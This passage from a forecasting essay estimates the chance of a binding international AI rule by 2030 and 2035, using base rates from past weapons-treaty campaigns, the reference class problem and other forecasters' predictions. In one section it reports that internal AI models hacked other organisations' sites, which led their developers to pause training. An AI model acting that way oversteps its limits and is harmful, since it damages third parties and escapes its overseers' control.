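Those shares include the germ weapons campaign, which finished at three years and four months. The AI campaign has already passed that age without a rule, so it can no longer finish so early. Life insurers make the same correction when they price a policy for a sixty-year-old and ignore everyone who died at forty. The forecaster divides the share at the later age by the share at the present age, which gives the chance that the campaign will still have no rule, and subtracts the result from one:

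- By the end of 2030: 1 − (0.727 ÷ 0.909) = 0.20
- By the end of 2035: 1 − (0.545 ÷ 0.909) = 0.40

The chance of adoption is therefore about 20 per cent by the end of 2030 and 40 per cent by the end of 2035.

A simple count gives the same answer. Ten of the eleven campaigns were still running at 3.5 years. Two of the ten, on cluster munitions and landmines, had a treaty by 7.6 years, and two more, on blinding lasers and the partial test ban, had one by 12.6 years. The count works because all four unfinished campaigns are already more than 12.6 years old. The four treaties had also entered into force by those ages, so counting only treaties in force gives the same figures.

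Ten cases are too few to give a precise figure. If two of the ten succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true chance of success runs from 3 to 56 per cent. If four succeeded, it runs from 12 to 74 per cent.

### When both leading powers must accept the rule

Companies in the United States and China build the strongest AI systems, so a limit that either country ignored would do little. Under the leading-power test, the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns count as unfinished. None of the ten campaigns then succeeds within 7.6 years, and only two do within 12.6 years, so the forecast falls to 0 per cent for the end of 2030 and 20 per cent for the end of 2035.

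Zero successes in ten campaigns doesn't mean the true chance is zero. If it were 10 per cent, all ten would still fail about one time in three, since 0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35. The zero also depends on when the period starts. If diplomats had taken three months longer over the germ weapons treaty, which both superpowers joined, it would have fallen inside the period and the figure would be one in eleven, or 9 per cent.

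The simplest correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. If *s* of *n* cases succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one will is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). No successes in ten cases gives 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent, and two in ten gives 3 in 12, or 25 per cent.

Laplace's rule ignores the length of the forecast period. It would also give 8 per cent for the next week, because no campaign got its rule in the same week of its life either. A forecaster can check the 8 per cent by counting years instead of campaigns. The eleven campaigns spent about 303 years in total without a rule that both leading powers accepted, and four eventually got one, a rate of 1.3 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of such a rule is 5 per cent by the end of 2030 and 11 per cent by the end of 2035. This method assumes a campaign is as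 likely to succeed in its thirtieth year as in its fifth, so it probably underestimates a young campaign's chances.

The corrected figures are therefore 5 to 8 per cent for 2030 and 11 to 25 per cent for 2035. The upper end for 2035 is generous because it dates the laser ban to its adoption in 1995, although the United States did not ratify it until 2009. Counting success only from American ratification would leave one success in ten.

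### Other start dates and other lists

The raw figures change a great deal with choices that reasonable forecasters could make differently:

| Choice | Any rule by 2030 | Any rule by 2035 | Both powers by 2030 | Both powers by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven campaigns, AI dated from May 2023 | 20% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| AI dated from January 2017 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI dated from September 2025 | 27% | 45% | 9% | 27% |
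| Only the seven finished campaigns | 33% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Sixteen, adding the five further treaties | 14% | 57% | 0% | 29% |
| Fifteen, adding four failed efforts to the eleven | 14% | 29% | 0% | 14% |
| Seven campaigns that began after 1990 | 29% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Four campaigns for rules with new inspections | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The four failed efforts are the 1974 proposals on cluster munitions, the radiological weapons treaty, the promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them, and the nuclear-free Middle East.

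Dating the AI campaign from the Asilomar principles of 2017 gives an estimate of zero, because no weapons campaign finished between its tenth and twenty-fourth years. The list has only six campaigns of that age, so the zero reflects a gap in the data and is no reason to think a ten-year-old campaign can't succeed within the next decade. Moving the start date by only six months, from May 2023 to the British summit that November, also raises the estimates from 20 and 40 per cent to 27 and 45 per cent, because the germ weapons treaty is counted again.

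The 2035 estimate for a rule that both leading powers accept never exceeds a third. No campaign that began after 1990 has produced such a rule.

The autonomous weapons campaign is 13.6 years old, so it needs its own calculation. Five other campaigns reached that age without a treaty, and none of them produced one in the next nine years. Laplace's rule gives a 14 per cent chance of a treaty after zero successes in five cases, whether the deadline is 2030 or 2035. But the CCW's experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument by the end of 2028, and most of those five campaigns had no such mandate at the same age. A forecaster should put the chance of a treaty without the leading powers well above 14 per cent, and rely more on the details of the talks than on the five cases.

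### The reference class problem

Each of these figures is correct for some group of campaigns, and the AI campaign belongs to several of those groups. It targets a dangerous technology, it began after 1990, and one version of its goal needs inspectors. A case's probability depends on how someone classifies it, and every case fits many classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. People usually assume it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. Forecasters who call a probability their own opinion still face the problem, because a reasonable opinion also has to start from some view of which cases are alike. Hájek's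 answer is that every probability is conditional, so an AI treaty has a probability only given some description of the campaign. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which description to act on in practice.

The traditional advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. For AI, the narrowest relevant class is campaigns for rules with new inspections, which has only four members, too few for reliable statistics. Broader classes have more members, but they mix proposals to ban a laser that few wanted with proposals to disarm superpowers.

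Forecasters sometimes obscure this difficulty by using the phrase "outside view". In a 2021 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched the phrase beyond real statistics to cover loose analogies, deference to experts and simple distrust of strange claims. He wanted writers to drop it and name the method they were using. By that standard, "the nuclear test ban took decades, so AI will too" is an analogy with one case. The eleven-campaign curve is a base rate, though a weak one because the campaigns were hand-picked.

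### Combining a base rate with the news

In a 1993 paper, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo made the best-known argument for starting a forecast from past cases. Kahneman had once joined a team writing a school curriculum, and its members estimated that they would finish in about two years. One member who gave that estimate knew of similar teams. When Kahneman asked him how those teams had done, he recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

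That answer had two parts, a failure rate and a duration. People who apply the lesson to treaties tend to remember only the duration.

Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, found that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust for the particular case, mostly in small steps. How much weight the details deserve depends on whether people with detailed knowledge have predicted similar things well before. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

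A treaty seems closer to the nuclear case, because governments take years over both and leave evidence as they go, such as mandates, drafts and budgets. People who follow AI diplomacy closely are therefore worth listening to, but there is no proof that they can forecast ten years ahead.

### Do nine years for weapons mean nine years for AI?

Weapons treaties took about nine years, but that supports the common forecast of about nine years for an AI rule only if several other things are true.

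Nine years is a sound summary of the finished campaigns, but using it as a forecast ignores the unfinished ones and assumes that the AI campaign will succeed. Estimating the probability of a binding rule by a given date avoids both mistakes.

The AI rule also has to resemble the rules on the list. A promise about particular uses, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, resembles them fairly closely. A cap on training would need inspections, which past campaigns took decades to win, so the forecast for a cap should be lower.

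AI's military value is another reason to lower the forecast. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, a May 2026 Brookings analysis, judged that neither government was likely to accept binding limits on its own military AI. It said President Xi might still want official talks to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Such talks rarely start as treaty negotiations.

Governments may not take the treaty route. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the American dialogue with China to produce agreements that constrain both countries' AI, with only modest limits on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. If diplomats share that view, the two countries could cooperate for years without writing a binding rule, just as the nuclear powers stopped testing without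 one. This lowers the chance of a treaty but may not lower the chance of restraint.

AI develops much faster than warheads did, but diplomacy has not sped up to match so far. The CCW's experts on autonomous weapons have met for about ten days a year, regardless of what AI companies released. Rapid progress can speed up a treaty only by frightening governments, so forecasters should adjust for how frightened governments are, without adding a second adjustment for the progress itself.

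### Whether the alarm has come

Guest's forecast started from a moment of alarm, but he did not predict when it would come. Later in 2023, a report written for an AI safety group in Bristol estimated a 60 per cent chance of such alarm among American and Chinese policymakers by 2026, with a range of 48 to 72 per cent. Possible triggers included direct briefings to legislators on extinction risk, incidents in which AI systems acted on their own, large jumps in AI ability, and prominent people calling for a moratorium.

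Most of this has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training of new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" of AI development. By mid-September, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

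Whether the Bristol forecast came true is a matter of judgement, because it depended on drastic measures becoming possible, which nobody can observe directly. The alarm is real, and 60 per cent looks like a good forecast of it, but the measures have been mild. The US and Chinese presidents agreed on an incident channel and a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

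If September 2026 was the moment of alarm, Guest's estimate of about four years and the skewed curve he had in mind (a lognormal distribution) imply that 56 per cent of successful efforts would finish by the end of 2030 and 98 per cent by the end of 2035. Multiplying by his 40 per cent chance of serious negotiations gives overall chances of 23 and 39 per cent for those dates.

Those figures are high for an inspected limit that covers the United States and China. Of the twelve treaties timed earlier, only the ban on chemical weapons created a new inspection body and has both countries as members. It took 24 years. Guest also assumed a hard push by advocates. A forecaster who was only 60 per cent sure that the present alarm is strong enough to meet that assumption would cut Guest's figures to 14 and 23 per cent.

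### An adjusted forecast

Past scares sped up some treaties but not others, so alarm justifies a moderate increase in the odds. Doubling them is a reasonable judgement, though it isn't derived from statistics. For example, doubling the odds turns a 5 per cent chance (1 to 19) into about 10 per cent (2 to 19).

The table starts from the yearly rates, because the survival curve is too erratic with so few cases. The rate is 3.1 per cent a year for any binding rule and 1.3 per cent for one that both leading powers accept. For rules with new inspections that both accept, it is 0.6 per cent, based on one success in 165 years of campaigning.

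| Rule | Record, by 2030 | Record, by 2035 | Odds doubled, by 2030 | Odds doubled, by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any binding limit on powerful AI | 12% | 25% | 22% | 40% |
| One that the US and China both accept | 5% | 11% | 10% | 20% |
| An inspected cap on training that both accept | 2% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

For a rule that both countries accept, tripling the odds instead would give a 14 per cent chance by 2030 and 28 per cent by 2035. A forecaster who thought alarm made no difference would keep the estimates at 5 and 11 per cent.

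The lower starting figures already account for the two governments' reluctance to accept limits, so there is no separate deduction. The estimate for any binding limit is the least certain. It includes a treaty among countries that don't build the strongest systems, which could come as quickly as the landmine ban did, but no government has offered to host one.

### What other forecasters think

Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions and later scores them, has several questions about an AI treaty. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", and a related question asks about signing such a treaty. *AI singularity props* is a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of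 forecasters with strong track records.

| What forecasters were predicting | Date of forecast | Chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China "be party to any AI regulation treaty" of this kind | October 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | Metaculus |
| Such a treaty "signed by the US and China" | August 2025 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 | Metaculus |
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029" | June 2026 | 9% | Metaculus |
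| "a new international organization focused on AI safety", with at least three G7 members, before 2029 | July 2026 | 35% | Metaculus |
| "an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA", before 2030 | December 2024 | 50% | Metaculus |
| US-China agreement "restricting frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks", before 2027 | May 2026 | 8% | *AI singularity props* |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds, by 2030 | May to June 2026 | 50% | Forecasting Research Institute |

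The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Changing "party to" to "signed by" raised the chance for 2035 from 25 to 40 per cent. Some gap makes sense, because an American president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves. But the gap was far larger in late 2024, when the Metaculus forecast was 37 per cent for joining a treaty by 2040 (in October) and 70 per cent for signing one (in December). Only about two dozen people had answered each question, so much of that gap may come from who happened to answer.

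The estimates for both questions fell during 2025, and the table includes none from after the September 2026 summit. The deadlines differ slightly from the ones used here because "2030" on Metaculus means 1 January 2030. Allowing for that difference, the estimates of 16 and 25 per cent for joining a treaty are a little above the 10 and 20 per cent in the adjusted forecast.

The 9 per cent forecast for an agreement before 2029 is further from the record, which implies about 3 per cent for a binding rule by then, or 5 per cent with the odds doubled. But "reach an agreement" doesn't require a treaty, and an informal deal is easier to get. The 8 per cent on Manifold is harder to defend. Traders set that price with seven months left, when the record implied less than 1 per cent. Prices in small markets are often too high for unlikely events, because nobody earns much by correcting them.

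Governments are much more likely to act alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an American, British or European restriction on a model's release at 25 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

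The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed foreign policy experts between April and June 2026 and got 362 responses. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that more than 80 per cent expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Fully coherent governance meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. The median score for expected coherence was 29 out of 100, which is not a 29 per cent chance of a treaty. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, had a question on how adopting a binding treaty would change the world, but none on how likely one was. The most common answer on how a multilateral treaty might begin was a deal between the United States and China. Most respondents lived in North America, and two-fifths of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

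Forecasters can now put such questions to AI systems as well. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best of these systems match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well they do on more unusual questions. Forecasts about a treaty in 2035, whether from humans or AI, are hard to test because nobody can score them for another nine years.
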